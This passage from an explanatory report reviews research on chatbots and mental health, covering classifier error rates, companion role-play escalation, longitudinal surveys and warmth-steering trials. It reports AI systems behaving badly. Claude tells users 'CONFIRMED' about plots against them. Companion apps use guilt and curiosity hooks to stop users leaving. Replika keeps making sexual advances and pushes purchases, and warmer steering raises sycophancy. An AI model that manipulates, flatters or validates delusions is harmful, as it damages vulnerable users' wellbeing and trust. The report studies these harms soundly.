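In this example, that is (0.01089 − 0.01) ÷ 0.89 = 0.001, the correct answer. But the correction is accurate only if the estimate of specificity is. Suppose OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis or mania is an uncorrected count of flagged users, from a classifier with 90% sensitivity. If its specificity is 99.99%, about 530,000 of 800 million users show real signs. If it is 99.95%, only about 180,000 do. To tell those two classifiers apart, OpenAI would have to check many thousands of unaffected users by hand. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives and that small differences in measurement can change the results, but in its announcement it doesn't give the error rates or say whether it corrected for them.

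Classifier errors can also make heavy users appear to be in more trouble than light users, even if the two groups are equally well. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 10,000, and one flag is enough to count a person, someone who exchanges 200 messages a week has about a 2% chance of being wrongly counted each week, compared with 0.1% for someone who exchanges ten.

Anthropic's first screening step reduces false alarms, though it also discards about 12% of the conversations that should have stayed in. Severe cases are still so few that small rating errors matter. The 0.076% rate for severe reality distortion means about 1,140 conversations. If Opus 4.5 had wrongly rated just 1% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe, that alone would have produced about 1,100. There is no evidence that it did, and the summaries of these conversations, in which Claude tells people "CONFIRMED"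 about plots against them, suggest that many were real. But the researchers compared its ratings with human ones on only 50 conversations. The two matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. That is accurate enough to identify broad patterns, but not to measure a rate of one in 1,300.

When Sharma and colleagues used a classifier to find users who treated Claude as their master, it also mistakenly returned users who made Claude call them master.

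### What outsiders can't check

Both research teams published the instructions they gave their classifiers, so anyone can test the instructions on other chat logs. But outsiders can't run them on the original conversations, check a sample of flagged users, or see what the companies measured but chose not to publish. Some internal findings leak. The Geek's *Люди всё чаще доверяют ChatGPT личную жизнь. В OpenAI заметили тревожную тенденцию*, a Russian summary of a New York Times article, says that internal OpenAI documents put life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations. The company reportedly found that ChatGPT's relationship advice sometimes intensified users' emotional reactions.

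Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, blames much of the public's ignorance on deliberate secrecy by the companies. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, responded to the October figures by demanding that the company "Prove it", according to Greenbot's *OpenAI admits 1.2 million ChatGPT users discuss suicide weekly*. Privacy is an obstacle to publishing the chats themselves, but it is a weaker excuse for withholding error rates, which don't identify anyone.

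Outsiders can set up test accounts, but companies can dispute the results. The non-profit Common Sense Media created more than a dozen teenage accounts and found that ChatGPT often alerted parents late or not at all to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that the testers may have finished before the parental controls became active. According to The Korea Times, Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came through only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI could settle the dispute by publishing how long alerts take on real users' accounts.

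### Data that would show change within a person

Sharma and colleagues had to treat each conversation separately for privacy reasons, so they could not tell thirty conversations with one lonely user from single conversations with thirty users. Phang and colleagues showed that a company can follow individuals by attaching labels to an internal account number without storing the conversations, but they lacked data from the start of each person's use. OpenAI could measure incidence by taking everyone who opened an account in a particular month, excluding those who showed signs of attachment in the first two weeks, and reporting how many first showed them in each later month. It could also report how many flagged users still set off the classifier four weeks later, which would distinguish lasting dependence from a bad week.

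Finding out whether assistants cause these harms would require comparing similar users. Companies already give different versions of a model to different groups, and could report whether new signs of dependence became more common in one group than another. Phang and colleagues argue that users should have to opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being. This would make the group studied smaller and less typical.

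Even with complete records, a company would learn little about users' lives outside the chat. Someone who stops using ChatGPT might have made friends, switched to Gemini or gone into hospital, and their account would look the same in all three cases.

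## How role-play with companion characters escalates

OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures describe general-purpose assistants. On companion apps, much of the conversation is fiction, so a threat or a declaration of love in the log may be what the user asked for.

### How a character works

On Character.AI, anyone can create a character for other people to talk to. The creator has to supply a name and a greeting, and can add a description and a longer definition, according to *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026). The app feeds this text to a language model, which generates the character's replies. Chai, a rival app, let creators choose keywords such as "bubbly" to shape a character's replies, according to *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023).

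The persona text normally stays in the context window with the story, and stored memory can bring back events from earlier sessions. A character whose creator described him as possessive will therefore still be possessive after a month, even if the model has lost the details of the first week. Users often write actions between asterisks, and the model replies with actions for the character.

Many role-play apps also let users edit a reply or reject it and generate another. Suppose one reply in ten takes the scene further than before. A user who generates ten versions has a 65% chance of seeing at least one such reply. If he keeps the most extreme version, the other nine disappear from the story, and the model continues from that version as if it were normal.

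Developers can also train or instruct a model to stay in character. This makes for better fiction, but it also means that suggesting the user call a friend counts as a mistake, because it breaks character. In one Replika chat, a user wrote that his own character had died, and Replika's character drove off.

### From a mild scene to a dark one

A teenager might role-play with a companion character written as a ship's captain who is proud and protective of his crew. In the first week, the captain scolds the boy for climbing the rigging in a storm. Then he asks what is troubling him, and the boy mentions a quarrel at school. The captain says that nobody ashore understands him. When the boy misses an evening, the captain acts hurt, and the next time he acts angry. By the fourth week, he is threatening to punish the boy for having other friends, which is roughly what a jealous captain would do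 at that point in the story.

Suppose each reply in a role-play is half a point more intense than the last, on a scale from 0 to 100. At 20 replies a day, the intensity would rise 70 points in a week, though a reader comparing two consecutive replies would barely notice a difference. A filter with a fixed limit would eventually catch explicit sex or gore, but it would probably miss a character's jealousy, because a line like "You were with them again" is harmless in most conversations.

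*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models, which screen messages for harmful content. It rated them by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of real cases a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard both scored 0 on control, manipulation, infidelity and disregard for the user, even when given the researchers' own safety policy. A guard trained on failures from the same benchmark reached 78 on control, but only 46 on manipulation and 24 on disregard. *AICompanionBench* (Ren and Ebrahimi, 2026) found a similar weakness in 20 models tested on 2,123 real Replika conversations. The models could be effective at spotting explicit harm but were limited with implicit harm.

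Akpinar and colleagues propose adding up warning signs over time, but this is harder in fiction. Four of the eight behaviours they look for are claims to consciousness, human experience, a body or emotions, and a model playing a sea captain makes such a claim whenever the captain says his hands are cold. The researchers excluded requests for role-play from their training data to focus on the model's own behaviour.

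Liao and colleagues also measured when companions' behaviour becomes harmful. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user in 1,300 scenarios, and ten models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, played the companion. The share of conversations with harmful behaviour rose from 9.8% after one turn to 28.1% after seven. In 84% of the harmful seven-turn conversations, the companion's first reply was acceptable.

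A longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail, so this pattern may not be escalation. The published figures imply that roughly 5% of the seven-turn conversations first went wrong on turn one, 6% on each of turns two and three, 4% on each of turns four and five, and 2% on each of turns six and seven. New failures became rarer towards the end, even though the simulated users had instructions to press for them. The test is good evidence that checking only the first reply misses most failures, but not that each reply is riskier than the last. Seven turns are also far too few to show what happens over weeks.

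### What users' own chats and posts contain

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of real companion chats. It covers 35,390 excerpts that 10,149 people posted, mostly as screenshots, on a Replika forum on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. Replika behaved harmfully in 29.3% of the excerpts.

| Replika's behaviour | Share of harmful excerpts |
|---|---|
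| Harassment and violence | 34.3% |
| Disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity | 25.9% |
| False or misleading information | 18.7% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% |
| Encouraging substance abuse or self-harm | 7.4% |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% |

The 29.3% figure doesn't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use, because people post the chats that shock or amuse them. The researchers found harm in 22.7% (454) of the 2,000 excerpts they coded by hand, so GPT-4o, which labelled the rest, seems to have been quicker to call an excerpt harmful. Most of the chats also predate today's models.

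Sexual misconduct made up 16.3% of the harmful excerpts and often arose from role-play. Some users said Replika kept making advances after they refused. Other scenes turned violent in a single reply, which a filter that checks one message at a time could catch. In one, a user wrote that they had fallen to the ground, and Replika described shooting them.

To study what people want from Character.AI, Kieserman and colleagues collected 5.8 million character descriptions and analysed 2,468 of them (1,468 from the most popular characters and 1,000 chosen at random), along with 2,078 Reddit posts. Many of the intimate characters were young, masculine and more powerful than the user, for instance as the user's boss. But the descriptions show only how creators want their characters to behave, not what the characters go on to say.

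*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) sorted posts from two Reddit forums about AI risks and chatbot addiction by theme, placing 176 under addiction, dependency and displaced relationships. One person described about a year of dependence and a disgusting reply that may have ended it. If sudden jumps to darker content drive people away, the stories that last for months will tend to be those that darkened slowly.

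All these studies counted content rather than measuring change over time. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured change. The researchers asked 110 companion users to talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, participants' views of it had begun to converge on their views of their own companions. This suggests that people bring an existing way of relating to chatbots to a new one, but the study measured perceptions, not whether the conversations grew darker. A direct test of gradual escalation would score the same users' stories week by week.

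### When users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companions respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps, saying goodbye after four exchanges. Two people then judged whether the companion's reply manipulated the user, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at a secret.

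| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37.4% without Flourish, a well-being app that the researchers had included as a contrast.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The chatbot then gave each person a randomly assigned response, either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. After the neutral farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for another 16 seconds. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent an average of 3.60 more messages and stayed for another 98 seconds. The other four manipulative replies had smaller effects but also kept people longer than the neutral farewell. Curiosity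 and anger explained the effects better than enjoyment did. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

The ratio is large because hardly anyone stays after a normal goodbye. An extra 82 seconds once a day would add up to 41 minutes a month. Nobody measured whether participants would have come back the next day or whether the tactic would wear off. In another experiment, people who read an exchange in which the companion grabbed the user by the arm were more inclined to stop using the app, but the "one more thing" line had no such effect. A company that wanted longer sessions could therefore use the most effective line with little harm to its reputation.

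### Children and role-play

Zhang and colleagues report that some of the Replika users who complained of unwanted sexual advances were minors. Sewell Setzer III, whose mother sued Character.AI's maker, was 14. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18.

*CAREBench* (2026) tested how seven models respond to prompts about risks to children, including one that discouraged seeking outside help and another about grief after a model update. Averaged over three runs, failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4, though the newer GPT-5.5 did much better. *CAREBench* sent the prompts directly to the models. A companion app adds an age check, a filter and a character written by another user, any of which could raise or lower the failure rate.

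Researchers can test those layers only by registering accounts as minors. Common Sense Media did this with ChatGPT, and the dispute over how long its test accounts had been active showed how much that can matter. To test for slow escalation, researchers would have to keep one story going for weeks on each account, and run the same story on an adult account to see what the child protections change.

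### Who drives the escalation

Users clearly drive some of the escalation. In a popular challenge on the Replika forum, members gave the chatbot an imaginary weapon to see what it would do. Some Character.AI users complain that characters bring in too much sex and violence, but many complain of too little. Zhang and colleagues separate harm that the AI starts from harm that the user starts and the AI joins in or tolerates, but they give examples of these roles rather than counts.

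When the user starts the escalation, the model can still either resist or go along. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, created nine simulated users, including people with depression, trauma or eating disorders, and gave each a romantic Replika partner. After 40 exchanges of small talk, the simulated users raised risky subjects. Overall, 15.2% of Replika's replies were harmful, but the figure was 56.2% when users with trauma talked about alcohol or drugs. Replika's replies mostly expressed curiosity and care, and almost never disapproval. It usually failed by going along warmly with whatever the user had said.

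The persona may matter less than one would expect. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested three Character.AI characters and found at least five harmful responses in 86.7% of trials with a bully, 85.0% with a friend and 92.5% with a therapist. However, these conversations were about a crisis, and a possessive persona could still make a large difference in a romantic role-play.

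Of the possible influences on escalation, the choice of model has the strongest evidence. *CompanionSafe* tested every model with the same characters, and the share of seven-turn conversations that were harmful ranged from 5.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 57.9% for Qwen3-32B. A companion app could probably prevent a good deal of harm by switching models, even if it kept the same characters.

The effect of the companies' wish to keep people talking is harder to isolate. The apps in the farewell study earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, and Flourish, the only one without manipulative replies, is a public benefit corporation. But Chai, which shows advertisements, had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the other five. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers also talked to randomly chosen popular characters, so some of the clinginess may have come from personas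 that users wrote. The clearest signs of a commercial motive are chats in which Replika encouraged people to buy it virtual clothes or pay for a more advanced relationship.

### The case for dark fiction

People wrote violent and erotic stories together on internet forums long before chatbots could join in. Kieserman and colleagues found that many Character.AI users want something close to romantic fiction, often with a dangerous man and an unequal relationship, while others want to explore a fantasy world. The popular characters in their sample typically had about 29 million messages each. Someone who enjoys a mafia romance doesn't necessarily want a violent boyfriend in real life.

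Several of the studies above would count such stories as harmful. Zhang and colleagues include potential harm that no user complained about, and *CompanionSafe* counts it as a failure when a character has an affair. GPT-5.6 Luna, the safest model overall, failed 27% of the infidelity scenarios, but an affair could be central to the plot.

Taking these stories away can also hurt people. When Replika removed erotic role-play in early 2023, users reported something like grief, and the company restored it for some of them a month later. Their reaction shows how much they valued the role-play, but it could also be a sign of dependence. The popularity of dark role-play doesn't prove that it's harmless, and it's rarely clear from a Reddit post whether the writer is an adult. Still, the content of a story is weak evidence that its author is in trouble.

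### Telling fiction from something else

How a user handles the story is more informative. Someone writing fiction tends to behave like an author, rewriting the captain's lines, skipping the dull voyage home, or killing him off and bringing him back. If the story has stopped being fiction to her, she might apologise to the captain for being late, hide things from him, or ask his permission to see a friend.

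A single message can't show whether role-play has escalated, because people are polite even to characters they have just met. When the chatbot in the farewell experiment role-played grabbing departing users by the arm, 43.5% of the replies that the researchers coded were polite. One participant who had known the character for 15 minutes offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". A classifier would need to look for a pattern over weeks, especially users changing their real plans to suit the character.

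An app could also pause the story to ask whether the user has cancelled anything this month because of the captain, or would find it hard to stop for a week. Asking whether the captain is real would achieve little, since people can become attached to a chatbot while knowing what it is. Some users would lie, and many would resent the interruption, so it would make sense to ask only after long use or when the log already shows signs of a problem.

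## Surveys that follow the same users for months

Chat logs record what people type, but not whether their lives outside the chat get better or worse. Researchers can find that out by surveying the same people more than once.

### What a second survey adds

A survey taken only once can show that chatbot use is correlated with loneliness or well-being, but not that it affects either. Older adults in Guangzhou who used chatbots for company were less lonely than those who didn't, according to *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*. But Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions. Chatbots may comfort the first group and harm the second. Both results could also appear without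 chatbots having any effect, if sociable older adults are more willing to try new technology and unhappy people are more likely to look for someone to talk to.

A longitudinal study measures the same people more than once, so it can show, for example, whether heavy chatbot use or loneliness came first. It can also separate change within a person from differences between people. Lonely people may always use chatbots more than others do, and that would not be evidence of harm. It would be more worrying if a person became lonelier than usual after using a chatbot more than usual.

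A common tool for this is the cross-lagged model, which is a pair of equations. With surveys in January and May, they are roughly:

loneliness in May = a × loneliness in January + b × chatbot use in January

chatbot use in May = c × chatbot use in January + d × loneliness in January

Researchers estimate the four weights from the data. Weights a and c measure how much people stay the same. Weight b measures whether, among people who were equally lonely in January, the heavier chatbot users were lonelier in May. Weight d measures whether, among people who used chatbots equally in January, the lonelier ones used them more in May.

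Even a clear result for b can mislead. Suppose two men rate their loneliness as 5 out of 10 in January. One is usually at 7 but is having a good week, and the other is usually at 3 but is having a bad one. By May, both are back to their usual levels. If lonelier people use chatbots more, the first man is probably the heavier user. The model will then link heavy use to a later rise in loneliness, although the chatbot had no effect on either man.

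With three or more surveys, researchers can estimate each person's usual level and study departures from it, though this doesn't always work. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) surveyed students three times, but the version of the model that accounts for each student's usual level failed to reach a solution.

### Loneliness in four countries

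For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), published in *Psychological Science*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia every four months for a year. Of the 2,149 people who completed at least one of the four surveys, 979 completed all of them, according to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026). In each survey, participants reported how often they had used chatbots over the past four months for social purposes, such as companionship or advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they had felt.

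Between 26% and 30% of participants used chatbots socially at any given time. People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to report more social use in the next, and people whose use had increased tended to report more isolation four months later. Folk described the two effects as small and similar in size, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. He also cautioned against calling the pattern a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could make them both lonelier and more interested in chatbots.

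The size of the effects is another reason to avoid the word. Suppose each effect were 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ). If someone's isolation rose by one standard deviation, his chatbot use would rise by 0.05, which would add only 0.0025 to his isolation. A loop that weak would die out almost at once for the average person, though it could be much stronger in a few people.

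Folk and Dunn also used a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes this to connection being a more stable part of how people see themselves, so any change would be subtle. That is plausible, but the measure of isolation was a single question, the analysis was exploratory, and only one of the two measures showed the worrying result. Another study would need to replicate that result before anyone relied on it.

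The surveys also asked about events such as moving house, breaking up and becoming a parent. Hedrih reports that people felt less connected after a breakup but didn't use chatbots more. This counts against the rival explanation that such events cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. However, a list of events can miss other changes, such as a friend gradually ceasing to call.

### A year on Character.AI

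Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, studied people much more involved with chatbots. They surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, 439 of whom answered again about a year later. Everyone had used the app for more than a month before the first survey, and about half for more than a year. The study therefore missed the start of most people's habits, as did OpenAI's study of heavy voice users.

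People who used the app intensively at the start tended to confide in it more and use it more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers controlled for how much they did both at the start. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217. This fits Shi and colleagues' argument that many people drift into emotional use without seeking it.

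The link with well-being is much weaker. Heavy use at the first survey had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. The researchers found an indirect link of −0.03 standard deviations, or about 0.04 points on a seven-point scale, because people who used the app heavily at first tended to keep doing so, and those who kept doing so had lower well-being.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that sustained use went with lower well-being mainly because people spent less time with others. Their figures suggest that this explains less than a third of the link. For intensity of use, the part explained by time spent with others is −0.02, and the rest is −0.06. The second figure isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the effect is zero.

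The order of events is also unclear, because the researchers measured all three parts of the explanation (chatbot use, time with other people and well-being) in the same follow-up survey. Someone who had spent that week in bed with flu might well report more chatbot use, less time with other people and a lower mood. The first survey didn't ask about time with other people, so nobody can tell whether it had fallen.

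Of the 439 people, 108 had stopped, and the researchers gave them a zero for intensity, companionship and self-disclosure. A zero is reasonable for time spent chatting, but the self-disclosure scale starts at 1 and measures how easy it is to open up to a chatbot. A person can stop using an app and still think it was easy to talk to. The paper also describes these people in one place as having left Character.AI and in another as no longer using chatbots. If some had moved to ChatGPT, zero would be wrong for them.

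Counting the people who stopped could also produce a link between use and lower well-being even if use does no harm. If some quit because they had found a partner, they would have zero use and high well-being. The researchers got consistent results when they repeated the analysis without these 108 people. That reduces the concern but doesn't eliminate it, because a new partner could also lead someone to cut down without stopping.

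### Motives and attachment

A smaller study suggests that people's reasons for using a chatbot matter more than how often they use it. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) recontacted 149 adults a year after a five-week experiment, and 114 replied. Those who had reported any social motive in 2024, such as relieving loneliness, scored about half a point higher in 2025 on a five-point scale of problematic use, as did those who had used AI to escape from stress. The scale covers things like losing control over use and neglecting other parts of life. Most scores were low, and only seven people scored above the middle of the scale.

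Emotional use accounted for 77% of the link between social motives and problematic use, while frequency of use accounted for 22%. The true gap is probably smaller, because the researchers measured emotional use partly by asking whether people used AI to manage their feelings, and their scale of problematic use also covers turning to AI to relieve anxiety. They also measured problematic use only in 2025, so some people may already have had the problem when they reported their motives.

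Hwang and colleagues studied companion users for four weeks. The study's generic chatbot received each person's earlier conversations as context. Each week, the people who reported more attachment and dependence also saw the chatbot as more capable of thinking and acting, felt more friendship towards it and engaged with it more. The study didn't measure whether people became lonelier or happier.

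Only 84 of the 110 participants finished. If those who found the chatbot a poor substitute for their own companions were more likely to drop out, that alone could have made participants' views of the two look more alike over time.

### Young people

Hu's study followed a group close to adolescence, 1,200 vocational students in China aged 17 to 24, through one semester, with surveys about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by chatbots in the second survey were less lonely in the third, but feeling supported also predicted more social anxiety, which predicted more loneliness. The reduction in loneliness appeared mainly among students who already had good support from family and friends. In Guangzhou, by contrast, the link between chatbot company and lower loneliness was stronger among older people with less human connection.

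In Hu's study, average depression scores were almost the same in the second and third surveys (12.39 and 12.45), but the share of students above the cut-off for moderate symptoms rose from 55.0% to 72.9%. These figures are hard to reconcile, and the main model adjusts for depression scores, so Hu's results need to be read with caution.

Evidence on younger teenagers includes *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which sorted Reddit discussions into 53 topics. Some described attachments to companion chatbots that had come to disrupt school and friendships. These accounts show that such harm can happen, but people wrote them afterwards and chose to post them. Studies of adults may be a poor guide to teenagers. Suh and colleagues found more problematic use among older participants, but only 3 of their 114 participants were aged 25 or under.

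### How dropouts distort the results

Attrition, the loss of participants before a study ends, matters most when the people who leave differ from those who stay. In the Character.AI study, 63% of participants left. Nearly all of them had stopped using Prolific, the recruitment site, so the researchers couldn't contact them. About 92% of those still on the site replied.

Suppose that chatbots harmed 10% of the original 1,182 people, and that those people left the study at twice the normal rate. Twice 63% would be more than everyone, so the doubling has to apply month by month. To end with 439 people after a year, the study would have to lose 7.4% of the unharmed and 14.8% of the harmed each month. The same calculation works if harmed people leave at half the normal rate:

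| Monthly dropout among harmed people | Unharmed people left | Harmed people left | Observed rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the normal rate | 422 | 17 | 4% |
| The normal rate | 395 | 44 | 10% |
| Half the normal rate | 369 | 70 | 16% |

The true rate is 10% in every row. If the researchers instead observed a rate of 10%, and harmed people had left twice as fast as others, the true rate would be about 22%. A larger study with the same pattern of dropout would be wrong by just as much.

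People with a mental-health condition can realistically be twice as likely as others to drop out of a survey that follows them for months. In the study by Suh and colleagues, 74% of those who dropped out had reported a condition, compared with 47% of those who stayed. That works out to a dropout rate of about 33% for people with a condition and 13% for people without one.

Dropout followed a different pattern in the Character.AI study, where heavy users and people with higher well-being were both less likely to return. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 among everyone in the first survey to 4.41 among those who answered the second, at least partly because more of the satisfied people had left.

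Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this with a method called Heckman selection. It first estimates how likely each person was to return, given their answers in the first survey. It then adds a term to the later equations to adjust for unmeasured ways in which the people who returned might be unusual. This works only if those unmeasured differences follow a particular statistical pattern, which nobody can check for people who never came back.

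The method also works best with a variable that affects whether people return but doesn't separately affect their well-being. In this study, that variable is mainly the number of tasks participants had completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted who came back. However, people who spend many hours on paid surveys may be short of money or company, and either could lower their well-being.

### Other explanations and points of agreement

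These studies rely on people's own accounts of their chatbot use and their feelings. A person in a low mood may remember more evenings alone with a chatbot and rate her friendships more harshly, which would make chatbot use and worse friendships appear linked even if neither had changed. Usage records would help correct errors in reported use, if participants agreed to share them, but not the harsher ratings of friendships.

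The chatbots also changed while Zhang and colleagues collected data, between September 2024 and May 2026, and they had no information about Character.AI's updates during that time. If an update made characters more possessive halfway through, the results would average the effects of two versions of the chatbots. Findings about one year's chatbots also may not apply to the next year's.

In the adult studies, earlier motives and habits predicted some aspects of later use. Intensive use of Character.AI predicted more companionship and confiding, and social motives predicted problematic use. The measured links between chatbot use and adults' later loneliness or well-being were small on average. Among Hu's students, feeling supported by a chatbot went with less loneliness but more social anxiety.

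A small average drop could still include serious harm to a few people. The Character.AI study's average drop of 0.04 points, for example, would result if one person in 50 lost two points and the others didn't change.

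## Randomized trials lasting several weeks

The surveys could not rule out that a breakup or a lost friend had caused both the loneliness and the chatting. A large randomized trial can, because random assignment spreads such events about evenly across the groups. This holds only for comparisons between the randomly assigned groups, a limit people often forget when discussing the best-known trial.

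### Assigned conditions and chosen minutes

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 adults talked to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the trial alongside their analysis of heavy voice users. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice, or a more expressive, engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation. Some participants received a daily personal prompt, such as what they were most grateful for. Others received a daily non-personal prompt, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest could talk about anything. This made nine groups of about 109 people.

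The researchers measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. In the revised version of the paper, neither the mode nor the kind of conversation had a significant effect. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot did worse, whichever group they were in.

The result about heavy use is observational, because the researchers didn't assign how many minutes each participant spent with ChatGPT. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but individual averages ranged from 1 to almost 28 minutes. A man whose girlfriend left him in the second week might become lonelier and start talking to ChatGPT for 25 minutes a night. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start wouldn't account for this, because he wasn't lonely then. Fang herself was wary of people concluding that heavier use is necessarily harmful, according to MIT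 Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*.

The trial does contain a fairer test of whether extra minutes cause harm. Random assignment to the engaging voice rather than text raised average use from 4.4 to 6.2 minutes a day. If extra minutes did a lot of harm, the engaging-voice groups should have ended up worse off, but they were not significantly worse off. However, the difference was less than two minutes a day, and voice differs from text in other ways, so this is evidence only against a very large harm per extra minute.

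The first version of the paper, from March 2025, made stronger claims. It reported that voice users ended up less lonely and less dependent than text users, though these advantages faded with heavy use. It also reported that personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended ones. The differences were small. The largest coefficient for voice was 0.11, on a 1-to-5 scale of emotional dependence.

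Those claims came from comparisons that held daily minutes constant. This partly undoes the randomization, because the mode affected how many minutes people spent with the assistant. Six minutes a day was ordinary for someone with the engaging voice but unusually high for someone with text. Comparing people with equal minutes therefore compares typical voice users with heavy text users, who may have had more reason to want company.

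On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and also socialised slightly less. As Fang and colleagues acknowledge, the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the change of season could explain both changes.

### Whom people would rather confide in

At the start and end of the same trial, participants also said whether they would prefer to talk to a human or an AI about personal issues. Shi and colleagues report how the answers changed:

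| Kind of conversation | Preference for a human | Preference for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
| Open-ended | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

This is stronger evidence than the result about heavy use, because the trial assigned conversation types at random. The non-personal group also used ChatGPT for the month, so familiarity with it can't by itself explain the shift. Something about discussing personal matters, or being free to, made people more willing to do it again.

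It is less clear that the shift is harmful. About 70% of the participants had never used a companion chatbot. Some may have expected the chatbot to be useless for personal problems, found it fairly good, and sensibly changed their minds. The answers also describe what people would prefer, which may not match what they do. Loneliness and socialising did not differ significantly between the groups, so there is no sign that people had begun to avoid their friends by day 28. Asking the same people six months later whom they had talked to about their last serious problem would be a better test of path dependence.

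### Setting the warmth of a chatbot

Fang and colleagues changed the chatbot's manner with written instructions, which a determined user can sometimes get a model to stop following. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector for more control.

When a language model reads text, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, then revises that list layer by layer until it can predict the next token. A steering vector is another list of the same length. At one chosen layer, the software adds it to the model's own numbers:

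new numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

When the multiplier λ is 0, the model behaves as usual. At +1 the software adds one copy of the vector, and at −1 it subtracts one. To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues collected about 16,000 examples in which a warm reply and a cold reply answered the same message. The warm replies contained things like jokes, claims to have feelings, and signs of investment in the user. They then adjusted the vector, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the cold ones more likely. The method requires access to a model's internals, so they used Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta lets anyone download, rather than ChatGPT.

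When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner halfway through, strongly steered versions moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale of warmth, while models that had only written instructions moved by about four points.

The vector also raised the share of sycophantic answers on tests of sycophancy, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5. The trial used a narrower range, from −1 to +1, but its warm versions were almost certainly more agreeable as well as friendlier. When a warm version had an effect, the trial can't show whether friendliness or agreeableness caused it.

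The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of a chatbot, ranging from very cold to very warm. Participants were asked to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomized whether they discussed emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Of the people who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed until the last. Dropout was similar in every group, so attrition is much less of a problem than in the year-long Character.AI survey, which lost 63% of its participants.

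### Falling enjoyment and growing attachment

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the chatbot was from 0 to 100. The warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. The gap narrowed because ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Participants found the warm and cold versions about equally helpful throughout.

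Attachment, however, increased. At the end of each week, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. This separation distress was 6 points higher on average with warm versions, and it grew faster with them over the month. Participants also felt less understood by the chatbot over time, and this decline was faster with warm versions. The rise in separation distress alongside falling enjoyment is the split between wanting and liking that addiction researchers describe.

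The rise in distress is weaker evidence of a gradual build-up than it seems, because most of it came in the final week. In earlier surveys, "finished this week" meant a break until Monday, but in the last one it meant losing access to the chatbot. Some participants may have become more attached over the month, or they may have been answering a question about a real loss for the first time.

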